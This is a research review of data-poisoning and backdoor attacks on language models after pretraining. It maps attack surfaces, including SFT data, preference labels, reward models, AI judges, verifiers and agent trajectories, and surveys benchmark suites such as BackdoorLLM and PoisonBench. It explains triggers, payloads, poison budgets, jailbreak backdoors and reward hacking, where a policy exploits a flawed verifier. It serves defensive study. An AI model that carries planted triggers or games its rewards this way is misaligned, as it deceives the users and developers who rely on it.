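# Threat Surfaces Missing from Language Model Poisoning Benchmarks

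## Where can an attacker poison a language model after pretraining?

A large language model is trained in two broad phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. During post-training, its developer turns it into an assistant or an agent using a far smaller, more deliberately assembled set of example answers, human judgments of answers, automatic scores, and recordings of completed tasks. Data poisoning is tampering with what a model trains on so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

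NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as an attack by someone who controls part of the training data. It uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks through the model's weights. The boundary is less clear after pretraining, because much of the training signal is then scores rather than text. Tampering with the source of the scores can do the same harm as tampering with the text, and the term data poisoning covers both.

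### A harmless example

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to praise Brindle, a fictional coffee brand, whenever a user's message contains a certain rare phrase. The phrase is the trigger and the praise is the payload. The trained model has a backdoor if it produces the payload when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise.

An evaluator adds the trigger phrase to 200 ordinary questions, and the model praises the coffee brand Brindle in 184 of its answers, an attack success rate (ASR) of 92%. Without the phrase, the model praises Brindle in 6 of the 200 answers, a false trigger rate of 3%. The evaluator needs both rates because a model that praises Brindle in every answer has an ASR of 100% but is biased rather than backdoored. Any model will also praise a coffee brand in response to some questions about coffee, so the evaluator needs a clean twin, a model trained in the same way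 but without the poison, to see how much of each rate the attacker caused.

The poison budget is how much data the attacker may alter, and it should be reported as both a count and a share. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. They state the poison as a percentage of the refusals alone, so their 2% is 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the full set. A reader who took the 2% as a share of the full set would overestimate the number of poisoned examples more than fivefold.

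Triggers can take forms other than a phrase. In the threat model of *PoisonForge* (2026), the attacker's content appears whenever the model performs one targeted task. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists themes, long templates and cues in another language among known triggers. It also distinguishes backdoors from what it calls safety alignment drift, a general loosening or tightening of the model's refusals that no trigger controls.

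### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training recipes use different stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short round of fine-tuning, then large-scale reinforcement learning, then combining two specialist models into one. As *LoongSage* (2026) points out, the stages differ in where the supervision comes from, which is what matters to an attacker.

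Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first in all of these. The model learns to imitate example responses by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example response, $D$ the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to that response. (The letter $\pi$ stands for policy, the name for the model being trained in reinforcement learning.) The loss falls as the example becomes more probable, and nothing in it depends on whether the example is any good. An attacker who adds pairs in which praise for Brindle follows the rare phrase gets exactly that link trained in.

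To collect fine-tuning examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later assistants, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from users of OpenAI's API. Open recipes have since grown much larger and more mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown for Olmo 3, which has 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples. About 302,000 of them, or one in seven, come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, in which strangers supplied the prompts but not the answers.

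### Preference pairs and the reward model

Judging answers is easier than writing them, so the next stage usually trains the model on comparisons. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into all the pairs it implied. A dishonest labeler could therefore corrupt up to 36 pairs with a single ranking of nine responses.

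An attacker here can rewrite the text of a pair, add new pairs, or only swap the labels, which is called label flipping. Someone who can only flip labels cannot write the rare phrase into a prompt. They have to find pairs where one response already mentions Brindle and use something already in the prompts as the trigger. NIST defines label flipping this narrowly, but Sanderson and colleagues use the term for attacks that also insert a trigger into the prompt, so two papers on "label flipping" may assume quite different access.

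In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pairs train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

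Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the reward model with weights $\phi$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. A flip exchanges $y_w$ and $y_l$. If the reward model already scores the better response 2 points higher, the correct label gives a loss of 0.13 and a small training step. Flipping the label raises the loss to 2.13 and pushes the score difference about seven times as hard, in the wrong direction. Flips on easy pairs therefore affect training more per item than correct labels on the same pairs, at least until the model has adapted to the flips.

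Developers can also download a finished reward model from a public repository. Then the attacker needs no labels, only a plausible upload.

### Training the policy on preferences: PPO and DPO

The reward model next serves as a stand-in for the labelers. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to maximize

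$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, $D$ is a set of prompts without labels, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. It is averaged over prompts, as the reward is, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

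The KL penalty also limits what a poisoned reward model can do. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the ideal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, a corrupt bonus of 0.5 for praising Brindle multiplies the odds of that praise by about 148. But if the reference model would write it once in a million answers, the ideal policy still writes it only about once in 7,000. In practice, PPO is limited further because it learns only from responses the policy samples.

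The prompts matter for the same reason. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, all 31,000 PPO prompts came from users. A prompt alone carries no payload, but the prompts determine whether the policy is exposed to the trigger while the reward model scores its outputs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves:

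$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_w) - \beta\,s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's, and $\beta s(y)$ replaces the reward. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly. A flipped pair therefore changes the policy directly, and there is no separate reward model to inspect.

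### AI feedback

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so a judge model often makes them instead. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). In the version Rafailov and colleagues describe, the only human supervision is a written rubric for the judge. The judge's labels and scores go into the same losses as before.

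An attacker could alter the judge model's weights, rubric, or input text. One judge may produce all of the labels, far more than a single human annotator would. In that case, a budget measured in poisoned items describes the attack badly, because editing one line of the rubric could shift thousands of labels.

### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses (64 in that work), and each response gets an advantage relative to the group:

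$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If a tampered verifier also rewards one wrong answer because it praises Brindle, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and that of the two correct answers falls from +1.73 to +1.29. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces praise for Brindle inside a correct solution along with the arithmetic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) notes that a group provides no training signal if all its responses earn the same reward. A verifier that accepts everything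 is therefore useless to an attacker.

Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments, arguing that it uses no outside preference labels and so gives an attacker nothing to corrupt. This is right for preference data and verifiable rewards. But DeepSeekMath ran GRPO against a learned reward model, so the protection depends on the source of the reward, not on the algorithm. RLVR also shifts trust to whoever writes the tasks, answer keys, unit tests and verifier code.

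*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) observes that outside mathematics and code, the verifier is usually a rubric, a learned judge or a hand-built checker. Many of these come from third parties. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) publicly released training environments with their verifiers. Companies also sell training environments. In *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, Stanciuc (2026) reports on a startup that builds simulated jobs for agents to train in.

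### Agent trajectories

An agent reads a web page or a tool's output, acts, reads the result, and acts again. The record of these steps is a trajectory, and developers fine-tune new agents on collections of trajectories. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) uses the SFT loss but computes it only on the agent's own outputs, keeping user messages and tool observations as context. Text that an attacker plants on a web page therefore becomes a trigger, a condition under which the model learns to act, rather than text the model learns to write.

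The suppliers are the models that generate the runs, the environments where they happen, and the repositories that host the results. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) published its fine-tuning data for anyone to use. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a company using synthetic trajectories to add agent skills to an open model with 744 billion parameters, so the starting weights also came from outside the company.

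### Noise, reward hacking and prompt injection

Preference data contains bad labels even without an attacker. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so honest labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. A few percent of malicious flips would not stand out among those disagreements. Poison differs from ordinary labeling errors in its pattern. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when it is independent of the prompt and the response once the true reward is known, and systematic when it depends on some property of the response. Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment in their survey, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without flips. But when errors cluster on a trigger or a brand, the model can learn the pattern.

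Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a flaw in its reward, and that flaw may be accidental. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which empty opening phrases could fool the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into such a phrase. In another study they cover, the researchers deliberately made a verifier reward a keyword, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the second flaw was planted and would have been poisoning if the researchers had been hostile. Training curves alone can't show whether a flaw was planted, so investigators also need a history of who changed the verifier.

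Prompt injection happens at run time and doesn't change the model's weights. For example, an attacker can put an instruction on a web page that gets a shopping assistant to recommend Brindle, but the effect ends once the page leaves the assistant's context. NIST distinguishes poisoning from prompt injection by whether the attacker controls training data or documents the model reads in use. Others use "poisoning" more loosely. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), for instance, also applies the term to retrieval corpora and memories, although poisoning these doesn't change the weights. Prompt injection does lead to poisoning in NIST's sense when a developer records an injected agent's run and trains the next model on it.

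### The surfaces and the access they need

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) objects that attacks after pretraining assume access to parts of the pipeline that ordinary web users cannot reach. This seems right for verifier code inside a company, but it is less convincing for chat logs, public datasets and shared environments, where an attacker may need only an account and an upload.

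| Surface | What the attacker alters | Access needed | What the trained model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | Prompts, responses or both | Annotation work, or a contribution to a dataset | Text to imitate |
| Preference labels | Which response counts as chosen | Annotator account, labeling vendor or dataset host | Under DPO, a push toward the wrong response; under RLHF, skewed scores |
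| Preference text | The prompts or responses in the pairs | Editing rights; for prompts, sometimes just use of a chatbot | The same, possibly with a new trigger |
| Reward model | Its weights | An upload that others download, or a place in its training team | Skewed scores for its own responses |
| AI feedback | The judge's weights, its rubric or the text it reads | The judge's supplier, the rubric file or the data under judgment | Skewed labels or scores, possibly on every item |
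| RL tasks | Questions, answer keys | Task vendor or public task set | Reward for wrong answers |
| Verifiers and environments | Checking code, unit tests, simulated tools | Environment author or code repository | Reward for unwanted behavior |
| Agent trajectories | Recorded actions, or the pages and tool outputs behind them | Dataset host, the model that generates the runs, or a site it visits | Actions to imitate in a given context |
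| Starting or teacher model | Weights or an add-on adapter | An upload to a model repository | Inherited weights, or a teacher's outputs to copy |

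## Which training stages do existing poisoning benchmarks cover?

Most poisoning benchmarks for language models cover only supervised fine-tuning. The main exception is PoisonBench, which covers preference data. Agent benchmarks mostly test tampering with an agent while it runs. No benchmark found so far includes attacks that corrupt a reward model or an AI judge.

### A lesson from image classifiers

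A benchmark fixes the models, data, training procedure and measurements so that people can compare attacks. Research on image classifiers shows how much fixing these conditions can change the results. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) first reproduced four published attacks under conditions close to those in the original papers, with success rates of 92%, 88%, 86% and 69%.

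The team then changed the conditions one at a time. With random flips and crops of the training images, which are routine in the field, the success rates of the first two attacks fell to 51% and 19%. On the widely used ResNet-18 network, the fourth attack's success rate fell from 69% to as low as 18%. Neither change was meant as a defense. The original papers had tested the attacks on setups that few practitioners would use.

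Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned data is a poor measure of the attacker's budget, because an attack's success at a given share can depend strongly on the size of the dataset.

### BackdoorLLM

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of over 200 experiments on models that generate text. It includes eight attacks, six model architectures and seven defenses. Its seven scenarios are wrong sentiment labels, slanted opinions, refusal of ordinary requests, compliance with harmful ones (jailbreaking), toxic text, biased text and wrong answers to math problems.

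Only five of the eight attacks poison training data, and all five do it through supervised fine-tuning. They differ mainly in the trigger, which can be a rare word, a topic, a date, one of several phrases, or several phrases scattered through the prompt. These models were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter.

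The other three attacks don't alter the training data. BadEdit rewrites selected weights, TA² adds a vector to the model's internal activations, and BadChain puts corrupted worked examples into the prompt. BadEdit worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 but much less well on the larger Llama-3-8B. BadChain produced the attacker's exact wrong answer on 9% of grade-school mathematics problems with Llama-2-7B, and on 84% with Llama-3-70B. A claim that larger models resist "backdoors" would therefore be true of BadEdit but false of BadChain.

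The data-poisoning results are easiest to interpret when the attack aims to make the model refuse requests. On Llama-2-7B, the five attacks averaged an 84% success rate with the trigger, and none exceeded 3% without it. The original model almost never refused these requests, so nearly all of the effect comes from the poisoning.

Jailbreak results are harder to interpret because some models comply with many harmful requests even without poisoning. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over the five attacks for poisoned models.

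| Model | Original, no trigger | Original, with trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21 | 26 | 34 | 84 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11 | 16 | 10 | 90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34 | 32 | 36 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84 | 83 | 58 | 89 |

The poison clearly worked on Llama-2-13B. The attack success rate on Mistral-7B was similarly high at 89%, but the original model already complied with 84% of the requests. Poisoned fine-tuning made Mistral-7B safer without the trigger, probably because the training data also included many refusals. The attack's effect is 6 points when measured against the original model with the trigger, and 31 points when measured against the poisoned model without it. Neither comparison isolates the poison's effect, because the results table doesn't include a model trained on the refusals alone.

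The attacker in these jailbreak tests also controlled half of the fine-tuning set, which contained 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones. Someone who contributes to another developer's dataset would rarely control so much of it. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, though, because with only 100 of them, the success rate of the rare-word attack fell only from 88% to 83%.

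Li and colleagues tested the seven defenses only against data poisoning. One used GPT-4 to detect prompts containing a trigger, and it performed poorly when the payload was a refusal. The other six change the model or how it generates text. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens during generation, cut the average attack success rate of refusal backdoors on Llama-2-7B from 84% to 0.1%. CROW, which trains the model's layers to behave consistently, cut it from 84% to 5%.

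CleanGen cut the average attack success rate of jailbreak backdoors from 84% to 42%. The other five defenses left it between 83% and 86%, so they had almost no effect. They look slightly useful in the paper's defense table because it mistakenly lists the undefended jailbreak rate as 96%, which is the figure for the sentiment-classification test. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors are easier to remove because the payload is always much the same sentence, while harmful answers vary.

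### Other suites for supervised fine-tuning

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) includes over 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models. Seven of the attacks use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. The other five need no training, because the attacker corrupts either examples in the prompt or documents that the model retrieves.

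The fine-tuning attacker in ELBA-Bench can contribute data, knows the training algorithm, and can change the model's parameters during fine-tuning. Even with this access, success varied widely. On Llama-2-7B, one attack reached 100% on all four datasets in the main classification test, while another reached only 8% on one of them.

ELBA-Bench's "false trigger rate" probably doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds on trigger-free inputs. On a set of Twitter posts, one attack on Llama-2-7B had a success rate of 100% and a false trigger rate of 99%. The same model classified 92.5% of clean posts correctly, which it could not have done if it gave nearly every post the attacker's label. The "false trigger samples" that Liu and colleagues used must therefore differ from ordinary posts, perhaps by containing part of the trigger.

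Some suites test detectors instead of attacks. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced PADBench, a collection of backdoored and benign adapters. *Z-PEFT* (2026), which reuses the collection, reports that it contains 13,300 adapters for base models such as Llama-2 and Qwen1.5. A detector receives only an adapter's weights and must classify the adapter as backdoored or benign.

*PoisonForge* poisons fine-tuning data and uses the task as the trigger. Its payloads are years, animals, places and people's names. If the payload were the coffee brand Brindle and the task were writing poems, the model would mention Brindle in its poems and nowhere else. Each fine-tuning set had 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, a far smaller poisoning budget than in BackdoorLLM's jailbreak tests.

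In the main test, which asked for poems, the payload appeared in 39% of outputs on average across 12 open models. Eleven of the models exceeded 70% under the attack settings that worked best on them. On unrelated tasks, the payload appeared in only about 0.5% of outputs. Some models also learned a general rule from the 10 examples. When the poison contained seven years, the models produced an average of 39 different years, so an evaluator who searched only for the original seven would have missed most of the payloads.

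The training method strongly affected attack success, as it had for image classifiers. In *PoisonForge*, the mean attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA but 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. *PoisonForge* attributes the gap to full fine-tuning diluting the poison's signal, but the full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, which could account for some of it. PADBench, BackdoorLLM's data-poisoning attacks and ELBA-Bench's fine-tuning attacks all rely on LoRA or similar methods, so their results may overstate the risk to a developer who fine-tunes all of a model's weights on someone else's data.

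*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., July 2026) is the newest suite of poisoned training runs. It includes about 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned at sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Poison made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, most often 10%, and every configuration had a matching clean model. *ToxScreen* tests whether a defender who has the model's weights, but not its training data, can recover the trigger.

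Some of ToxScreen's models, like BackdoorLLM's, can often be jailbroken without the trigger. The strongest jailbreak backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 82% with the trigger and 23% without it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 79% and 45%. Other backdoors rarely worked in some models. The strongest one for negative sentiment had an ASR of 85% in a 4-billion-parameter model, but only 5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Failing to find the trigger in those last two models would be weak evidence against a defense.

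ToxScreen also shows that evaluators need to test near misses, as well as prompts with no trigger, to measure how specific a trigger is. ToxScreen trained one 4-billion-parameter model to label harmful prompts as safe when the trigger was present. When random tokens replaced the trigger, 97% of them also flipped the label. The strongest backdoor of this type in the same base model activated on just 1% of prompts without a trigger. If both figures describe the same poisoned model, testing only trigger-free prompts would make the backdoor look precise even though almost any extra token activates it. In another model, a trigger based on one politician's name also worked with other politicians' names, at rates of up to 97%.

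### Suites that go beyond supervised fine-tuning

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisons 3% or 5% of the preference pairs and leaves the SFT data clean, except in a side comparison of poisoning at different stages.

The agent benchmarks *BackdoorAgent* (2026) and *MemoryDojo* (2026) do not require poisoned training trajectories. *BackdoorAgent* covers planning, memory and tool use, but it models an attack as a change to one component's computation or output during a run. *MemoryDojo* tests poison that persists in an agent's memory. It chains office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into long histories, then measures how a poisoned source affects the agent's later behavior.

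*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* is the closest thing to a test bed for verifiers. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately degraded verifiers, each with a fault in a single stage of the reward pipeline. An exact verifier also scores every response, which shows how far the faulty reward has departed from the true one at each training step. A poisoning benchmark could use the same setup, but these faults represent ordinary verifier errors, and no attacker chooses a trigger, a payload or a budget.

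### Coverage matrix

In the matrix, "covered" means the suite's main experiments use models trained on poison from that surface. "Partly" means the suite involves the surface but does not meet that standard, and the cell gives the reason. The reward-model column is for attacks on the reward model itself. Attacks on the preference pairs that train it belong under preference labels.

| Suite | SFT data | Preference labels | Reward model | AI feedback | Verifier or RL tasks | Agent trajectories |
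|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorLLM | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ELBA-Bench | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| PADBench | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| PoisonForge | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ToxScreen | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| PoisonBench | Partly: side comparison | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
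| BackdoorAgent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: mostly run-time changes |
| MemoryDojo | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: memory, not training |
| Optimistic Verifiers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: errors, no attacker | Absent |

The entries are based on the papers that introduced the suites, and some suites may have grown since. Li and colleagues, for example, promised to keep adding attacks and defenses to BackdoorLLM. Comparisons in later papers aren't always accurate. Hughes and colleagues write that BackdoorLLM neither varies the amount of poison nor evaluates defenses, but it does both. Searches of preprints since mid-2026 found only one new suite of poisoned training, ToxScreen. Those searches didn't look specifically for AI feedback, so its column is the most likely to be incomplete.

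## Why do most suites stop at supervised fine-tuning?

Researchers seldom explain why they left a training stage out of a benchmark. When they do, they mostly cite computing costs or the kind of attacker they had in mind. Other likely causes follow from how the training methods work, but the evidence for them is indirect.

### What researchers say about their own scope

Liu and colleagues exclude pretraining from ELBA-Bench on the grounds that attackers rarely have the access needed to poison it. That argument doesn't rule out any later stage, but ELBA-Bench includes only parameter-efficient fine-tuning and attacks that need no training. Liu and colleagues list as limitations the lack of defenses and of research into backdoored models' internals. They don't mention preference data or reinforcement learning, so they may never have considered including either.

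Fu and colleagues built PoisonBench partly because most earlier attack studies had concentrated on instruction tuning, a form of SFT. They used DPO for their main experiments because it is simple, stable and widely adopted. The four other algorithms they tried also learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. PoisonBench, the main suite for preference poisoning, therefore never trains a separate reward model or lets the policy generate its own training data.

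A side experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests a reason to avoid SFT. When they moved the poison from the preference data to the SFT data, attack success on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 3.6% to 86.4%. All three models they tested this way were similarly vulnerable, and they suggest that such a strong attack may be a poor way to compare models' robustness. Some SFT attacks do vary in success between models, however. The strongest negative-sentiment backdoors in ToxScreen had success rates from 5% to 85%, depending on the model.

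Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, are more explicit about their computing limits. They study poisoned data that also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. They tested 30 combinations of task, model and scenario with SFT, but ran each only once because of the computing power required. They also lacked computing power for a smaller test with DPO, so they started from two public models that others had already fine-tuned.

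Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO because of their threat model. GRPO as they define it uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. They acknowledge an earlier attack on decentralized GRPO, in which untrusted computers supply some of the sampled responses, but exclude it because they assume the developer trusts whoever provides the computing power. Neither assumption covers an attacker who supplies the tasks or the verifier.

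### Why feedback training is harder to benchmark

An SFT example contains the output the attacker wants, and the loss on that example falls only if the output becomes more likely. In preference training, the attacker can only rank one response above another, and DPO can satisfy that ranking without making the attacker's response more likely.

Suppose the chosen response in a poisoned pair praises Brindle and has a probability of one in a million, while the rejected response has a probability of one in a thousand. If training makes the rejected response a million times less likely and leaves the chosen one unchanged, the DPO loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.22 (with $\beta = 0.1$). The model has learned the preference but still almost never writes the praise. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's relative objective may explain their weak results with it. Their DPO attack succeeded at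 most 30% of the time, compared with at least 82% for their SFT attacks, although the models and tasks also differed.

Reinforcement learning gives the attacker even less control, because the policy generates the responses it learns from. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) expected RLHF to be harder to poison than SFT for this reason. In their setup, a malicious annotator writes prompts and ranks responses to train the reward model, but can't choose or label what the policy writes later.

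This probably also makes benchmarks harder to share. Everyone who fine-tunes on the same poisoned SFT file trains on the same target outputs, but two teams that run PPO with the same poisoned preference file will train on different responses if their policies differ. Publishing the poisoned data therefore doesn't ensure that both teams run the same test. Rando and Tramèr faced a related problem because collecting new human comparisons was too expensive. They reused public comparisons, in which annotators had judged other models' responses, and they warn that the attack might behave differently if annotators judged the responses of the model under attack.

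PPO also needs more models in memory. It uses the reward model and the frozen reference model alongside the policy, and usually a value model that predicts the reward. At 16 bits per weight, the weights alone of each extra 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB. Sanderson and colleagues updated all of a model's weights on one H100 GPU for SFT and on two for DPO. For PPO they used two GPUs and switched to LoRA. They don't say why, but memory is the likely reason. The switch makes it harder to compare the stages, because PoisonForge's results suggest that LoRA alone can change an attack's success rate a great deal.

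Results might also vary more between runs with RLHF, but the evidence for this is thin. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF brittle. Their training could easily produce models that wrote badly formatted or useless text, and they had to adjust the settings to prevent it. But they don't compare runs with different random seeds.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares how much results vary across seeds after SFT and after reinforcement learning, with three seeds for each model in its main experiments. It reports the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload. For one trigger in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this share already ranged from 29% to 87% after SFT, and the range was about as wide after DPO and GRPO, from 24% to 84%. However, the poison was in the pretraining data and the GRPO stage was clean, so results could still vary more when an attacker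 poisons the reinforcement learning itself.

### What a larger suite would cost

Suppose a suite tests five attacks at three poison budgets on four models, with three seeds each. That makes 180 poisoned models, plus 12 clean ones for comparison, one for each combination of model and seed. In the PPO suite, the preference data is poisoned, and all runs on a given model start from the same clean SFT version of it.

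| Training runs | SFT suite | Reward model and PPO suite |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 192 | 4 |
| Reward model | 0 | 192 |
| PPO | 0 | 192 |
| Total | 192 | 388 |

The number of runs roughly doubles. Using each reward model for all four policies would reduce the total to 244. Rando and Tramèr saved money in a similar way, by using 7-billion-parameter reward models to train both their 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter policies.

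The runs also differ in how much compute they need. Wu and colleagues needed about two hours for each SFT combination. If they used one GPU at a time, the SFT suite in this example would take 384 GPU-hours. If training a reward model takes as many GPU-hours as an SFT run, and a PPO run takes five times as many, the PPO suite would take 2,312 GPU-hours without shared reward models. That is six times as many as the SFT suite, or about 12 days on eight GPUs.

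The factor of five is a guess, and the real figure depends heavily on how much reinforcement learning the developer does. In *Agentic Backdoors*, training a 4-billion-parameter model took about 62 GPU-hours of SFT, 3 of DPO and 36 of GRPO. GRPO took less GPU time than SFT only because there was so little of it. It made 10 passes over 200 short tasks, with 16 responses per task on each pass, while SFT made five passes over about 144,000 examples. GRPO used roughly ten times as much GPU time per response as SFT used per example.

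Compute requirements only partly explain why most suites stop at SFT. DPO takes little compute once an SFT model exists, yet PoisonBench is the only suite that focuses on preference data. ToxScreen fine-tuned about 800 models, some with 70 billion parameters, so a small PPO suite was probably within its compute budget. Habit is another likely cause. BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench collect previously published attacks, and suites built this way tend to reproduce the literature's focus on SFT.

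### Is the omission reasonable?

Starting with SFT made sense, especially for teams with few GPUs. It is harder to defend stopping there.

Outsiders' lack of access to post-training data doesn't justify stopping at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because SFT examples are post-training data too. *Agentic Backdoors* describes post-training data as usually private and safe, and studies poisoned web text instead for that reason. If that description is accurate, it supports benchmarking pretraining but gives no reason to prefer SFT examples to preference labels.

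The description is also doubtful. Sanderson and colleagues write that third parties often supply both kinds of data, and that developers can't always verify it. According to Fu and colleagues, model owners usually don't know the full history of their preference data. Rando and Tramèr worry about developers who automatically train on feedback from millions of untrusted chatbot users. Vendors and public repositories also supply environments for reinforcement learning. The "clean" pipeline in *Agentic Backdoors* took its preference pairs from a public dataset and its training environment from an open-source project. These examples show that outside data can enter training this way, but not how much of it the largest developers use.

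Another defense is that RLHF looked hard to poison in early work. Rando and Tramèr could corrupt a reward model by poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs, but the backdoor reached the policy only when they poisoned about 5%. They thought this might be impractical for a real attacker. In their dataset, 5% is about 2,100 pairs, which would be a lot for one outsider to contribute, but it may be feasible for insiders. InstructGPT had about 40 labelers, so if they had shared the work equally, two of them together could have poisoned 5% of the data.

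Sanderson and colleagues give a different reason to distrust apparent robustness, which they call the single-attacker illusion. In their PPO experiments, poisoning only the SFT data or only the preference data had almost no effect, but poisoning both worked on the larger models. A suite that tested each stage alone would have made both look safe.

This doesn't explain Rando and Tramèr's result, though, because their main experiments also had poison in both stages. They poisoned the SFT data for simplicity, and they say the attack works without that step. That seems to conflict with Sanderson and colleagues' finding that 5% poison in the preference data alone had almost no effect. The two groups used different models and training settings, and without a shared benchmark it is hard to tell which difference matters.

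An attacker's easiest route depends on what the attacker can reach. A labeler who only ranks responses can't add SFT examples, and a company that sells training environments may have no access to them either. Fu and colleagues' result with Phi-2 suggests that SFT is the easiest route, but that is an argument for stopping at SFT only if attackers can reach the SFT data.

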